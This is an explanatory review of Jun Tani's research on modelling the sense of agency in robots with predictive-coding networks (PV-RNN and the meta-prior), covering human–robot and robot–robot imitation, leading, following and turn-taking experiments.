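# Jun Tani on the sense of agency and the self in social interaction between robots

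## What is the sense of agency, and how can a robot's network model it?

The sense of agency is the sense of being the one who generates an action. It accompanies voluntary movement so closely that people seldom notice it, except mainly when it fails, as in some symptoms of schizophrenia. Jun Tani, who leads the Cognitive Neurorobotics Research Unit at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, studies it in machines. He builds an artificial neural network, puts it in control of a robot, trains it on examples of movement, and observes what happens when the robot meets a person or another robot. He came to this work from engineering. Tani's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) first lists nine years at a construction company, then positions at Sony's computer science laboratory, the RIKEN Brain Science Institute, and Okinawa, where he became a full professor in 2017.

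### Agency, ownership and two kinds of self

The vocabulary comes from philosophy. In *Philosophical conceptions of the self* (2000), Shaun Gallagher distinguished the sense of agency from the sense of ownership, which is the sense that it is my body that moves or undergoes something, whoever caused it. Someone who reaches for a cup has both and cannot tell them apart. If someone pushes her from behind, she has the sense of ownership without the sense of agency, because she knows that it is her body lurching forward but also that she did not start the movement.

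Agency and ownership make up the minimal self, Gallagher's term for the basic, unreflective self of the present moment. The narrative self has a past and a future, and it forms through the stories that a person and others tell about that person. Tani and the philosopher Jeffrey White have used both ideas to interpret robots, but the agency studies start from a narrower idea, the sense of agency, which Ohata and Tani (2020) define in *Investigation of the Sense of Agency in Social Cognition* as congruence between an agent's intention in acting and the outcome.

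Congruence appeals to modellers because they can compute it from a network's predictions and a robot's observations. It differs somewhat from Gallagher's idea, though. He draws on a model by the neuropsychologist Chris Frith, in which the brain compares a copy of the motor command with the intention before any sensation comes back from the limb. A match at that stage gives the sense of agency, while a match with the later sensory feedback gives ownership. On this account, a patient can make exactly the movement she intended and still feel that she did not cause it. Ohata and Tani's congruence is between a prediction and what the robot then observes, which is closer to the second comparison. Gallagher had already raised a difficulty with this in his review, where he discusses a robot that Tani described in 1998 and asks how far feedback alone could supply even a minimal reference to self.

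### Two ways to remove the same error

Tani's group works with two theories, predictive coding and active inference. Predictive coding explains perception. An agent constantly predicts its sensations, and when a prediction fails, it revises its beliefs to reduce the error. Active inference explains action as another way to reduce that error, in which the agent changes the world until its sensations match the prediction.

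In *Human-Robot Kinaesthetic Interaction Based on Free Energy Principle*, Sawada, Ohata and Tani (2023) imagine a robot and a person dancing with both hands joined. If the robot expects their arms to swing left but the partner pulls right, it can change its expectation and go along (predictive coding), or keep its expectation and pull left (active inference), in which case the partner feels a counter-force. Usually it does some of each. Ohata and Tani link the strength of agency to the proportion of each. An agent with a precise, low-variance expectation should rarely change its intention and more often change the world, while an agent with a vague expectation should do the opposite.

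To work out that proportion one needs a single quantity that revision and action both reduce. Tani's group takes it from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who calls it free energy. For one sense and one layer of hidden variables, and without the constants that adjust for network size, Ohata and Tani's version comes to this:

$$F = \sum_t \left[ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2 + w \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_t)\,\Vert\,p(z_t)\big) \right]$$

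$F$ is the free energy, summed over all time steps $t$. $x_t$ is what the robot senses at step $t$ and $\hat{x}_t$ is what the network predicted, so the first term is half the squared prediction error. $z_t$ is the network's hidden state. The prior, $p(z_t)$, is the expectation about that state before the observation, and the posterior, $q(z_t)$, is the revised estimate afterwards. Both are bell curves, each with a mean and a variance. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two curves coincide and grows as they move apart. This second part is the complexity term, which in effect penalizes revising an intention. Its weight, $w$, is the meta-prior, and most of the results on agency come from changing it.

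### One time step of the network

The network that minimises this quantity is the PV-RNN, or predictive-coding-inspired variational recurrent neural network. Ahmadi and Tani (2018) introduced it in *A Novel Predictive-Coding-Inspired Variational RNN Model for Online Prediction and Recognition*. "Recurrent" means that each state depends on the one before, and "variational" means that the network approximates the posterior, because computing it exactly is intractable. The network runs on its own hidden states and, unusually, never receives observations as input. The outside world affects it only through the errors in its predictions.

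At the start of each time step, the robot's network uses its previous state to compute the prior, an expectation about the hidden state, and from this it predicts the next joint angles. These robots sense their own posture (proprioception) through their joint angles, and a robot with a camera also predicts what it will see. The predicted angles go to an ordinary feedback controller, which drives the motors to reduce the gap between the predicted and actual angles. This is the active-inference half of the loop.

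The predictive-coding half begins when new sensations arrive. The program compares them with the prediction and sends the error back through the layers of the network and through a short window of the recent past. At each step in that window, it adjusts a few adaptive variables, which shift the mean and variance of the posterior. The connection weights, which hold what the network learned in training, do not change. The network then recomputes the whole window from the revised posterior, which produces a new error, and the program repeats the adjustment for a fixed number of rounds. After the last round, the network predicts the next step and the window moves forward by one. Ahmadi and Tani call this procedure error regression.

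Ohata and Tani used a window of 30 steps, about eight seconds of movement, with 30 rounds of revision at each step. Since the network can revise every state in the window, a surprise changes its estimate of the last few seconds as well as its forecast. They liken this to postdiction in human perception, where people reinterpret an earlier event in light of a later one. In 2020, the process required too much computation to run in real time. The study used recordings of human movement instead of a live partner, so the robot's actions could not change what it sensed, and the study tested the revising half of the loop far more than the acting half. Sawada and colleagues later ran the loop in real time on a physical humanoid, and *Bidirectional Tutoring for Developmental Motor Learning in Robots* (2026) still uses the same error regression.

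Ahmadi and Tani write that the PV-RNN "is not a model of the brain", and they do not offer it as an explanation of any neurological data. In neurological versions of predictive coding, each layer makes its own prediction and passes its error only to the layer above, but in the PV-RNN the error in predicting raw sensations travels back through the entire hierarchy, because that is how engineers train recurrent networks.

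### Slow layers and fast layers

Each layer has a time constant, τ, which sets how slowly its units change. At every step, a unit keeps the fraction 1 − 1/τ of its old internal value and takes the remaining 1/τ from its new input. Ohata and Tani set τ to 2 in the fast layers next to the senses, to 8 in the layers above them, and to 15 in the associative module at the top, which joins vision to proprioception. If its input fell to zero, a unit with τ = 2 would keep about a thousandth of its value after ten steps, and one with τ = 15 would keep about half.

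In Ohata and Tani's data, a movement such as waving both arms three times took about fifty steps. A fast unit can follow each swing of the arm. A slow unit hardly changes during a swing, but it can hold longer-lasting information, such as which movement is under way and which comes next. Training reduces the overall error, which falls furthest when each layer carries information suited to its speed. The order of movements therefore tends to settle in the slower upper layers and their detail in the faster lower ones. Ohata and Tani assumed this division from earlier work, including a 2008 humanoid experiment by Yuichi Yamashita and Tani, and did not analyse it again. The division matters for agency because the two levels differ in certainty. A network's prediction of how a wave goes can be certain even when its prediction of whether a left or right turn will follow is not, and a robot and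 its partner can disagree about which movement comes next.

### What the meta-prior does

In a toy example, far simpler than any network in the papers, the hidden state is a single number and the prediction equals it. The prior mean is 0, the observation is 1, and all variances are fixed at 1. If m is the posterior mean, the prediction error is (1 − m)²/2 and the divergence is m²/2, ignoring terms that do not depend on m. Free energy is then (1 − m)²/2 + wm²/2, which is lowest at m = 1/(1 + w).

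| w | Revised estimate | Distance left to the observation | Divergence from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.004 |

The network discards its expectation almost entirely at w = 0.01 but barely changes it at w = 10, where most of the mismatch remains.

Ohata and Tani would count the last row as the strong sense of agency. Their definition by congruence does not obviously support this, because intention and observation end up agreeing in the first row, even if only because the intention has changed. The parameter w directly controls how well an intention persists despite contrary evidence, and a further argument is needed to connect this to a sense of being the one who acts. The parameter is also not specific to agency. In *Modeling Autonomous Shifts Between Focus State and Mind-Wandering* (2024), which also uses a PV-RNN,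 a high w strengthens top-down imagery and a low w strengthens perception.

The original papers' wording for w can be confusing, so "high" and "low" are safer terms than "loose" and "tight". In 2020 and 2021, Tani's group called a high w "looser" regulation of complexity and a low w "tighter", although a high w penalises revision more. In one sentence, Ohata and Tani describe the same high-w network as having tight regulation of the divergence and loose regulation of the complexity term, which are the same quantity. Later papers seem to have dropped both words, and there is no clear case of one that swaps them. Sawada and colleagues write of larger and smaller w. So do Wirkuttis, Ohata and Tani (2023), in *Turn-Taking Mechanisms in Imitative Interaction*, who add that a small value lowers the pressure on the complexity term, as the formula suggests. Ohata and Tani (2025), in *Characterizing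 the sense of agency in human–robot interaction*, write instead of how much priority the top-down process has, and *Predictive-Coding-Based Autonomous Regulation of Internally Generated and Externally Coupled Processing* (2026) uses "degrees of prior constraint".

The variance of the prior matters as much as w. If w stays at 1 in the toy example but the prior's variance shrinks from 1 to 0.1, the estimate is again 0.09, because a narrower prior penalizes any departure from it more heavily. A robot can therefore hold to its intention either because it learned a narrow prior or because the experimenter set w high during the interaction.

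Ahmadi and Tani demonstrated the effect of w in training with very simple data that included chance. A small machine repeatedly produced a 1, then a 0, then a random digit that had a 70% chance of being a 1. They trained seven networks on ten such sequences of 24 digits, each network with a different w between 0.0001 and 0.1. They then gave each network only the starting state of a training sequence and let it run. In their printed example, the network with w = 0.1 reproduced the whole sequence, including the random digits. The copy diverged at the 11th digit with w = 0.025, at the 8th with 0.01, and at the 6th with 0.0001. The network with w = 0.0001 got even the invariable digits wrong. Intermediate values of w captured the underlying probabilities best. Training with a high w led the network to imitate chance through deterministic chaos, in which a fixed rule produces irregular output.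 Such a network enters an interaction with a narrow prior, meaning that it predicts what comes next with high confidence even where the training data were random.

A value of w is high or low only relative to other settings of the same network, so values cannot be compared directly across studies. Ohata and Tani trained their main network with w between 0.0025 and 0.01, and the associative module at the top had the lowest value. Wirkuttis and colleagues set w to 3.5 in the bottom layer and multiplied it by ten for each layer above.

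Changing w after training is different because, as Wirkuttis and colleagues explain, it leaves the prior's learned dynamics unchanged and only draws the posterior towards the prior or lets it move away. Earlier studies had fixed a robot's character during training. Ohata and Tani wanted to know whether they could instead make one trained network keep to its own movements or follow a person's by resetting only w.

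## What makes a robot keep its own intention or follow a person?

In an earlier experiment by Hendry Chame and Tani, a person and a robot interacted through joint positions alone. The robot behaved more egocentrically when trained with a high meta-prior (w) and adapted more when trained with a low one. People switch between insisting on their own way and giving in, and Ohata and Tani wanted a single network that could do the same.

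They also wondered how anyone manages to do something different if the brain copies others by default. Mirror neurons, first found in the premotor cortex of monkeys, are active both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same, and they may underlie imitation. Tani's group had already built networks that imitated a partner, but these could only adapt because they had no prior to restrain their revisions.

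### A task with room for disagreement

The robot was Torobo, a human-sized humanoid torso with 16 joints, six in each arm and four in the torso and head. A person in a motion-capture suit performed a series of movements while a camera filmed, and software translated the person's posture into joint angles for the robot. The three movements were (A) waving both arms three times, (B) rotating the torso and arms to the left three times, and (C) rotating them to the right three times. Either B or C followed A, with equal probability, and A always followed B or C. Three people recorded ten sequences each. Each sequence had 400 time steps at 3.75 steps per second, so it lasted a little under two minutes.

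The 30 sequences had no labels, so a network had to learn from the raw signals alone that there were three movements, where each one ended, and that it could not predict what followed a wave. It learned to predict the 16 joint angles and a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels. To save computing time, a separate network compressed each image to 20 numbers, and the main network predicted those. The main network was small, with ten deterministic units and one random variable in its top level, the associative module.

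In Experiment 1, Ohata and Tani looked for a good balance between vision and proprioception. Lighting and reflections made the images much noisier than the joint angles. They trained one set of ten networks with a lower w for vision than for proprioception, and another set with the values swapped. On new recordings, the lower w for vision gave a visual error of 0.12 instead of 0.19, and a divergence in the associative module of 2.0 instead of 3.2. The error in joint angles was slightly higher, at 0.017 instead of 0.011. Their explanation is that visual layers with a high w cannot absorb the noise in the images, so the noise reaches the associative module and disturbs it. They used the version with the lower w for vision to study agency.

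### Changing the meta-prior after training

In Experiment 2, they multiplied every w in the trained network by 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 or 100, which gave values from 0.000025 to 0.25 in the associative module. They tested ten networks, each trained from a different random start, at all five settings, using recordings that were not in the training data.

The networks revised their hidden states much more at low settings than at high settings, and ended with smaller errors. The difference in error was clear for the joint angles but not significant for vision. Low settings also gave better forecasts one step ahead. The motor controller would receive the joint-angle forecast, so a robot at a low setting should move more closely in time with the person.

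Ohata and Tani write that the divergence in the associative module grew as w increased, the opposite of what happened in the other layers. This may be a slip, because in an example they describe in detail, the highest setting strongly suppresses the divergence. The discrepancy is worth resolving because one would expect to find the choice between B and C in the associative module.

They also compare the lowest and highest settings on a single stretch of one recording. At step 150, the person had been waving both arms. At both settings, the network had reconstructed the wave well and forecast a turn to the left (B), but the person turned right (C). Thirty steps (eight seconds) later, the low-setting network had revised its estimate of those eight seconds to fit the right turn, and it forecast that the turn would continue. The high-setting network reconstructed the turn poorly, and its forecast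 was almost the same as at step 150.

Left and right turns were equally likely in the training data, so the high-setting network was sticking to a more or less random choice. It had no goal that turning left would serve, and it lost nothing when the person turned right. In these experiments, "intention" means a prediction of the robot's own next movements, which is less than the word usually means.

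### Resisting a partner and leading one

Ohata and Tani relate the low setting to a robot that follows a person and the high setting to a person who follows a robot. Their experiment could produce only the first, because the person was a recording and could not follow the robot. Wirkuttis and Tani (2021), in *Leading or Following*, write that the study "lacks genuine interaction" for this reason. The study is good evidence that a high w makes a network resist a partner's movements, but it left open whether the partner would then adopt the robot's movements.

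The joint angles that the network received from the recordings were the person's, mapped onto the robot's body, so the proprioceptive error measured how far the robot's prediction was from that person's posture. In ordinary movement, it would measure how far the robot's own arm was from its target. The network could not represent this difference.

Ohata and Tani later applied the idea to a robot interacting with a person who could respond. *Characterizing the sense of agency in human–robot interaction* appeared in *npj Complexity* in 2025, according to the Okinawa institute's publication list. A human and a robot imitated each other, again through more than one sense. When the researchers gave the top-down process more priority, the robot behaved egocentrically and led the human more. When they gave it less, the robot tended to change its intention to match the human's.

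This is an advance on the recordings, because one party can lead only if the other gives way at least some of the time. Ohata and Tani support their conclusions by analyzing the network's internal states and how both partners behaved. The abstract of *Characterizing the sense of agency in human–robot interaction* gives the direction of the effects but not their size, and it does not mention asking the people how much they felt in control. The stronger or weaker sense of agency in its conclusions is the robot's, which the researchers infer from what the robot did and what happened inside its network.

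### Congruence without persistence, and the reverse

The 2020 results support the doubt about defining the sense of agency as congruence between intention and observation. The two agreed most at the lowest setting, which Ohata and Tani count as weak agency, and least at the highest, which they count as strong agency.

They could reply that the original intention, from before the observation, is the one that matters. Suppose a woman sets off for the door, someone pulls her to the window, and she decides that she wanted to go to the window. Her intention and the outcome are now congruent, but few people would say that she brought this congruence about. This seems right as a criticism of the low setting, but it gives little support to the high setting. If she keeps insisting on the door while someone pulls her to the window, she has kept her intention but failed to carry it out.

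When w is very high, the network stops revising its intention and runs through movements from memory regardless of what is happening around it, as a music box does. This is a difficulty for the idea that persistence alone is enough for a strong sense of agency, because it would mean that a machine unaffected by its senses has the strongest one.

Persistence and congruence occur together when the robot keeps its intention and the world comes to match it. This can happen with a live partner who gives way but was impossible with recordings, so the finding that the robot led the human more is better evidence about agency than anything in the 2020 results. But it also means that w alone cannot determine how strong the sense of agency is. The same robot at the same high setting would have a strong sense of agency with a compliant partner and a weak one with a stubborn partner.

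The multifactorial model in *Characterizing the sense of agency in human–robot interaction* offers a way to resolve this problem. Such models come from psychology. Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen, whom Ohata and Tani already cited in 2020, argued in 2008 that comparing predicted and actual feedback cannot explain the sense of agency by itself, and that people also draw on other factors, such as their prior intentions, their beliefs and the context. Studies of people provide good evidence for this. When a computer ignores someone's mistaken commands during a task, performance improves and the person's sense of agency can rise, even though fewer of the commands have any effect.

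If agency has several factors, congruence and persistence no longer have to agree. A robot that gives up its intention could gain on one factor and lose on another, and so could a robot that keeps its intention and meets a large error. This removes the contradiction in the definition, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because a suitable choice of weights could rank the robots by agency in almost any order. Ohata and Tani examined how well the model corresponded with their experimental results. A good correspondence would show that the model is consistent with the robot's behaviour and internal states, but not that it computes a sense of agency. To show that, one would want to fit the weights to people's reports of how much control they feel, and then apply them unchanged to the robot.

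### Evidence from people

In *Sense of Agency*, Haggard (2026) defines the sense of agency as the subjective experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the outside world. He separates this experience from the facts about who did what, because people sometimes feel that they caused something they did not cause, or feel no control over something they did. Whether a robot leads or follows is a fact about who did what, so a robot could lead without any sense of agency.

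Indirect measures do not easily solve this problem, even in people. Psychologists often use intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. Woolford and Suzuki (2026) conclude from experiments on interaction that binding mainly reflects how predictable the sensations and movements are, and much less whether anyone intended them. They do not think binding is enough to show human-like agency in an artificial system. Ohata and Tani's measures also concern prediction, so the same caution should apply.

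A Japanese study of human participants comes closest to a direct test of the free-energy idea. In *Sense of Agency as a Function of Prediction Errors and Uncertainties*, Kensaku Taniyama and Hideyoshi Yanagisawa (2024) changed the size of the prediction error by delaying the response to an action, and changed the uncertainty by varying how many senses carried the response. Error and uncertainty interacted, as their model predicted. The results suggest that uncertainty reduces the sense of agency when the error is small enough and increases it when the error is large enough. An earlier version of the work, *Modeling Sense of Agency using Free Energy*, written with Takuma Maki, also predicted an interaction, but between prediction error and sensory precision.

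A simplified calculation, which is not their full model, shows how such an interaction can arise. Suppose that the sense of agency falls as an outcome becomes more surprising, and that the expectation is a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Apart from a constant, the surprise at an error e is

$$S = \frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln \sigma$$

| | Surprise with σ = 1 (more certain) | Surprise with σ = 2 (less certain) |
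|---|---|---|
| Small error (e = 0.5) | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Large error (e = 3) | 4.50 | 1.82 |

The more certain expectation produces less surprise, and hence more agency, when the error is small, but it produces much more surprise when the error is large, because a confident prediction was badly wrong.

A robot with a high w could belong in either column. A high w makes the network revise its state as little as it would with a very narrow prior, which suggests the left column. But the network would also revise its state this little if its senses were very noisy, which suggests the right column, and sensory uncertainty is what Taniyama and Yanagisawa varied. If a high w is like a narrow prior, the robot that forecast a left turn and saw a right turn should have had an especially weak sense of agency. If it is like noisy senses, a high w should strengthen the sense of agency during such a conflict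 and weaken it when the partners agree. Neither reading supports the rule that a higher w means a stronger sense of agency. The comparison is loose, since a delayed response is quite different from a partner who has other plans.

Prediction error may not fully explain the sense of agency in people either. In *Perceptual sensitivity, but not metacognitive monitoring*, Takada, Wen and colleagues (2026) note earlier findings that the sense of agency also depends on detecting regularities between one's actions and what one senses. Someone who wiggles a mouse to find out which of several cursors is hers relies on these regularities and does not need an exact prediction. The 2020 experiment had no such regularity, because the robot's actions did not affect the recording. A process that detects regularities would therefore have registered no control at any value of w.

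### Telling one's own actions from a partner's

The PV-RNN computes its errors without identifying who caused them. Sebastian Kahl and Stefan Kopp published a model in 2018 that focuses on this problem. Like the PV-RNN, it minimises free energy, but its task is handwriting. The top of its hierarchy contains groups of similar movement sequences, the level below contains the individual sequences, and the bottom has separate parts for vision and motor control. The model uses the same stored sequences to write and to recognise writing. Predictions from higher levels drive the updates when it writes, and the incoming signal drives them when it observes writing.

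Kahl and Kopp then add a mechanism for the sense of agency. It combines cues from before an action's outcome with cues from after it, assuming that one's own body is more predictable than other people in both what it does and when. They gave the part that handles sequences no direct proprioceptive feedback, to see whether vision would be enough. In simulations that included altered feedback, the model correctly attributed its own actions to itself.

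This is nearer to the usual meaning of "I am the one generating this action" than a setting of w is. An attribution can be wrong, as Haggard's definition requires, and it can be checked against the facts. But Kahl and Kopp's mechanism does not address whether an agent should insist on its intention or give way, which is what Ohata and Tani set out to study. Their imitation task would also be a hard test for the mechanism, because the better two partners imitate each other, the more predictable each becomes to the other, and the harder it is to tell from predictability which of them produced a movement.

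## What happens when both partners adapt to each other?

Wirkuttis and Tani replaced the recorded person with a second robot, so that both partners could adapt and the researchers could compare what happened inside both networks. Error regression was still too slow to run in real time, so they simulated the interaction.

### Two robots with opposite preferences

The robots were small humanoids, and each network controlled six joints in its robot's upper body. As in the 2020 study, each robot learned to do movement A and then either B or C. Robot 1 learned from sequences in which C followed A 80% of the time, and Robot 2 from sequences in which B followed A 80% of the time. When the robots met, each network predicted its robot's joint angles and the positions of the partner's hands, but it revised its hidden state only in response to errors in predicting the hand positions.

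Each network was trained without a partner. It learned to predict a mirror image of the robot's own hands, and so learned that the other's hands always do what its own are doing. If a real partner then does something else, the network can reduce the prediction error only by changing its estimate of the current movement, which also changes what the robot does next. The robots therefore imitate their partners, although nobody programmed them to.

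Wirkuttis and Tani fixed the meta-prior (w) during training, at 0.005 (low) or 3.4 (high) in the bottom layer, and kept the same value during the interaction. For each robot, the table gives the share of its choices between B and C that were B. The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows how often the robots would match if each chose independently at the rates it showed during the interaction.

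| Robot 1 and Robot 2 | Robot 1 choosing B, alone → together | Robot 2 choosing B, alone → together | Observed matching on B and C | Matching if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low and high | 22% → 70% | 75% → 73% | 56 ± 23% | 59% |
| High and high | 24% → 17% | 75% → 61% | 31 ± 24% | 43% |
| Low and low | 22% → 52% | 44% → 20% | 42 ± 20% | 49% |

The low robot largely adopted the high robot's preference, while the high robot barely changed its own. In the bottom layer of their networks, the average divergence between posterior and prior was 109.1 in the low robot and 0.4 in the high one, so the low robot also did nearly all the revising internally.

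Some of these numbers differ from those Wirkuttis and Tani reported in their March 2021 preprint, *Controlling the Sense of Agency in Dyadic Robot Interaction*. In the preprint, the low robot's choice of B rose to 86%, and the three pairs matched 57%, 29% and 29% of the time. The preprint gave no chance level, but the published version puts it at 32%, which is how often two robots would match if they kept to their trained preferences (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8). Only the low–high pair matched significantly more often than that.

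This baseline is too low for that pair, though. Once the low robot chooses B 70% of the time, two robots choosing independently would match about 59% of the time, slightly more than the observed 56%. But the measure also undercounts late imitation because it compares the robots step by step. If one has begun B while the other is still finishing A, those steps count as a mismatch. A movement lasts 40 steps, so a follower that copied every choice ten steps late would match on only 30 of the 50 steps in which at least one robot was doing B or C, or 60%. The observed rate therefore fits both faithful but late imitation and a robot that just does B more often. The change in the low robot's choices is better evidence of following than the matching rate.

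### Why two yielding robots missed each other

In the low–low pair, Robot 1 moved towards B while Robot 2 moved towards C. Each robot adjusts to the other's adjustments, so neither has a stable movement to follow.

But networks trained with a low w also performed badly alone, which is another possible cause. The program that labelled the movements could not identify 15% of what these networks produced, compared with 6% for networks trained with a high w. Robot 2 had seen B in 80% of its training examples but chose it only 44% of the time by itself, so it had hardly any preference to give up. In the preprint, Wirkuttis and Tani blamed this randomness for the failure to synchronise.

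The 2023 turn-taking study helps separate the two causes. Wirkuttis and colleagues trained all their networks with a high w and lowered it only for the interaction, so these robots had learned their movements well but still yielded. This time, pairs in which both robots had a low w did synchronise, matching more than 80% of the time on average. This figure includes A, on which the robots never differed, but they also matched above chance on both B and C. Mutual yielding therefore does not by itself prevent coordination. Presumably a small random fluctuation makes one robot start B slightly earlier, and the other follows. The failure in 2021 seems to have come mostly from what the low-w networks had learned.

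### Taking turns

If training fixes w, it also fixes who leads. People, including small children, don't keep the same leader for long. Wirkuttis and colleagues cite the psychologist Jacqueline Nadel, who watched pairs of infants too young to speak. When one infant carried an upside-down chair on his head, the other did the same. Such pairs could also swap the roles of imitator and model.

To look for exchanges of this kind, Wirkuttis and colleagues kept the five networks that best reproduced the trained preferences. They gave each robot 50 values of w, from 0.001 to 5, and ran every combination with each network, for a total of 12,500 interactions of 1,000 steps each. When one robot's w was clearly higher, that robot led. When both values were high, the robots ignored each other, and matching on B and C fell to about 15%. When both were low or intermediate, the robots did B together about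 as often as C and switched frequently between the two. Their movements were noisy at low values and steadier at intermediate ones.

They also measured transfer entropy, which is how much one robot's current movement helps predict the other's next movement, beyond what the other's own current movement predicts. Information flowed mainly from the robot with the higher w to the one with the lower w. Transfer entropy was close to zero in both directions when both robots had a high w, and about equal in both directions when both had a low or intermediate w.

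They call the frequent switching spontaneous turn-taking, and they count a turn whenever the pair goes from matching on B to matching on C or back. I think this count overstates how often the robots exchange roles, because the shared movement can change while the leader stays the same. If Robot 1 always led and Robot 2 copied every choice, Robot 1 would still choose B 20% of the time, so the shared movement would change between 32% of successive choices (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), and each change would count as a turn. The figure would be 50% if B and C were equally likely. The equal flow of information is better evidence that neither robot leads throughout, but it is averaged over a whole run, so it cannot show whether the robots alternate as leader or have no leader at all.

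Wirkuttis and colleagues then produced orderly turns by making the two values of w rise and fall in opposite phase, between about 0.005 and 1.05, with a period of 1,280 steps. In the run they show, Robot 1 led with C while its w was higher, Robot 2 led with B while its w was higher, and the flow of information reversed each time. They describe this as turn-taking with joint intention and compare it to speakers anticipating the end of each other's turns. The comparison seems too generous, because the experimenters set the schedule and neither network predicted when a turn would end. Wirkuttis and colleagues call the preset values a crucial limitation and ask how two robots could develop such an oscillation themselves. Ohata and Tani had suggested in 2020 that the two values might counteract each other, but did not build this.

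Letting each robot choose the w that minimises its free energy won't work. The divergence is never negative, so lowering w never raises free energy. In the earlier toy example, the lowest free energy at a given w is w/(2(1 + w)), which shrinks to zero as w does, so a robot that tuned w this way would end up always giving in. Wirkuttis and colleagues propose extending the formula so that free energy is lowest when the robots take turns. This might work, but we would learn less from a robot that takes turns because its objective rewards turn-taking than from one that comes to do so for some other reason.

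### When the partner is a person holding the robot's arms

When a person and a robot are in physical contact, both can sense a disagreement about the next movement as force. In *Cognitive and motor compliance in intentional human-robot interaction*, Chame and Tani (2019) trained three networks for the humanoid robot Torobo, with w set to 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001. All three used the same very low value during the interaction, so any difference between them came from training. In 54 trials of 75 seconds each, one person took hold of the robot while it was performing one of three movements and tried to steer it into another. Chame and Tani measured the force and how closely the robot's intended and actual movements resembled the one the person wanted.

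The robot with the lowest w was the easiest to steer in simulation, as expected, but not with a real person. Averaged over the three rounds of trials, the probability that the robot's intention matched the person's was 0.23 for the highest w, 0.62 for the middle one and 0.35 for the lowest. The lowest-w robot moved erratically, so the person had to work to keep it on course. The average force hardly differed (1.84, 1.83 and 1.97 newton-metres, respectively), perhaps because each joint switched to a yielding mode whenever the person pushed hard enough. This was a pilot experiment with one person and no significance tests. Still, the result complicates the rule that a lower w makes a better follower, and it is consistent with the poor performance of the low–low pair in the 2021 study.

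The follow-up was a demonstration without physical contact between the person and the robot. In *A Hybrid Human-Neurorobotics Approach to Primary Intersubjectivity via Active Inference*, Chame, Ahmadi and Tani (2020) released free software with a virtual robot, a dot on a screen that had learned to trace seven parts of a young macaw. A person moved the dot with a mouse, tried to get the robot to trace each part in turn, and then reported which parts they had attempted. The software recorded the network's states and the dot's path. The person's movement counted for 90% of the dot's position and the robot's for 10%, so it is hard to tell from the path alone who was following whom.

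Sawada and colleagues ran a more careful experiment on Torobo. The robot learned four cyclic arm movements and some of the possible transitions between them. An experimenter held both its arms and tried to force a change of movement every 200 steps, with w set to 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. They tested three networks, with ten attempts per network at each setting. A higher w meant significantly more force, a larger prediction error and a smaller divergence. Events followed a similar order at every setting. The force rose first, then the error and the divergence, and then the robot's prediction changed to the new movement.

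The researchers also tried transitions that the robot had never learned, with w at 0.01. These took more force, and only 24 of 30 attempts succeeded. A robot's resistance therefore depends on how familiar the transition is as well as on w, and it can be strong even when w is low.

The link between w and force is partly built into the controller, which adds a pull towards the predicted joint angles to the person's push, so a network that keeps its prediction must produce more resistance. We can also learn little about mutual adaptation from the experiment, because the experimenter followed a fixed list of transitions. Sawada and colleagues acknowledge that the interaction was "not fully interactive" for this reason, and they want to invite outside participants and study the human side too. In preliminary tests with w above 0.1, the experimenter could hardly start a transition and just followed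 the robot, which is the closest the study came to a robot leading a person.

In *Shall We Dance?* (Hashimoto, Tani and Kasahara, 2026), visitors hold hands with a custom-built robot and are free to improvise, changing the dance when they like. The robot's network, which is not a PV-RNN, stores each dance pattern as a stable cycle. It has no learned rules for moving between patterns, so it can in principle switch at any moment. This should avoid the trouble that Sawada and colleagues had with untrained transitions. The network also adjusts its speed to the partner's tempo.

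This is a demonstration with example traces and no data from visitors. When a partner pushed the robot towards another pattern, the prediction error rose and then fell as the network's state changed. Hashimoto and colleagues describe the loss of resistance as a sign that the robot has understood its partner's intention, but an arm that went limp would also stop resisting. It would help to know whether the robot continues the new pattern after the person stops pushing. The traces don't settle this, because the text and the caption disagree about which parts show the pushing.

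### Is this primary intersubjectivity?

The psychologist Colwyn Trevarthen introduced the term "primary intersubjectivity" to describe how infants and their mothers communicate. Chame and colleagues describe it as a voluntary exchange that relies on innate bodily abilities, such as following someone's eyes or noticing emotion in a gesture, and doesn't require a theory of what the other person thinks. Communication about objects comes later. Chame and colleagues agree with interaction theorists such as Gallagher, who hold that people mostly understand each other by interacting, and reason about other minds mainly when this fails.

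In the 2021 preprint, Wirkuttis and Tani argued that their two robots instantiate primary intersubjectivity, because predicting and inferring the other's intentions "emerge solely through dynamic interaction" and not through deliberation. The published version omits this argument. It also drops the phrase "sense of agency" and refers to strong or weak belief in an action intention.

The comparison has some merit. Neither robot reasons about its partner's beliefs, each robot's movements depend on the other's, and each can pursue its own movement or give way. Chame and colleagues read Trevarthen's account as a mixture of deliberation and compliance, and w does model a balance between the two. Imitation is also a plausible starting point. Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami (2021), in *Personogenesis Through Imitating Human Behavior in a Humanoid Robot “Alter3”*, distinguish imitation for learning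 from imitation for communication, and cite Trevarthen's and Nadel's work as examples of how imitation organises lively exchanges.

However, the absence of reasoning about minds is weak evidence, since most machines do not reason about minds. These networks have no separate representation of a partner. Because they learned from mirror images, they cannot represent that the other robot's intention is B while their own is C, and a mirror would work perfectly as their partner. A low-w network also followed a recording in 2020, and nothing in the model distinguishes a recording from a partner who responds, so only the experimenters can see that the robots influence each other.

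Some theorists would accept this, because they locate social interaction in the coupling between two agents rather than inside either one. But coupling is very common. Two pendulum clocks on the same beam can synchronise, and nobody thinks they understand each other. Chame and colleagues avoid this problem by adopting a stricter standard from the psychologist Vasudevi Reddy, which requires mutual acknowledgement, emotional involvement or engagement, as when two people share a smile. The robots don't meet this standard, because the model gives them no emotions and no response to being noticed.

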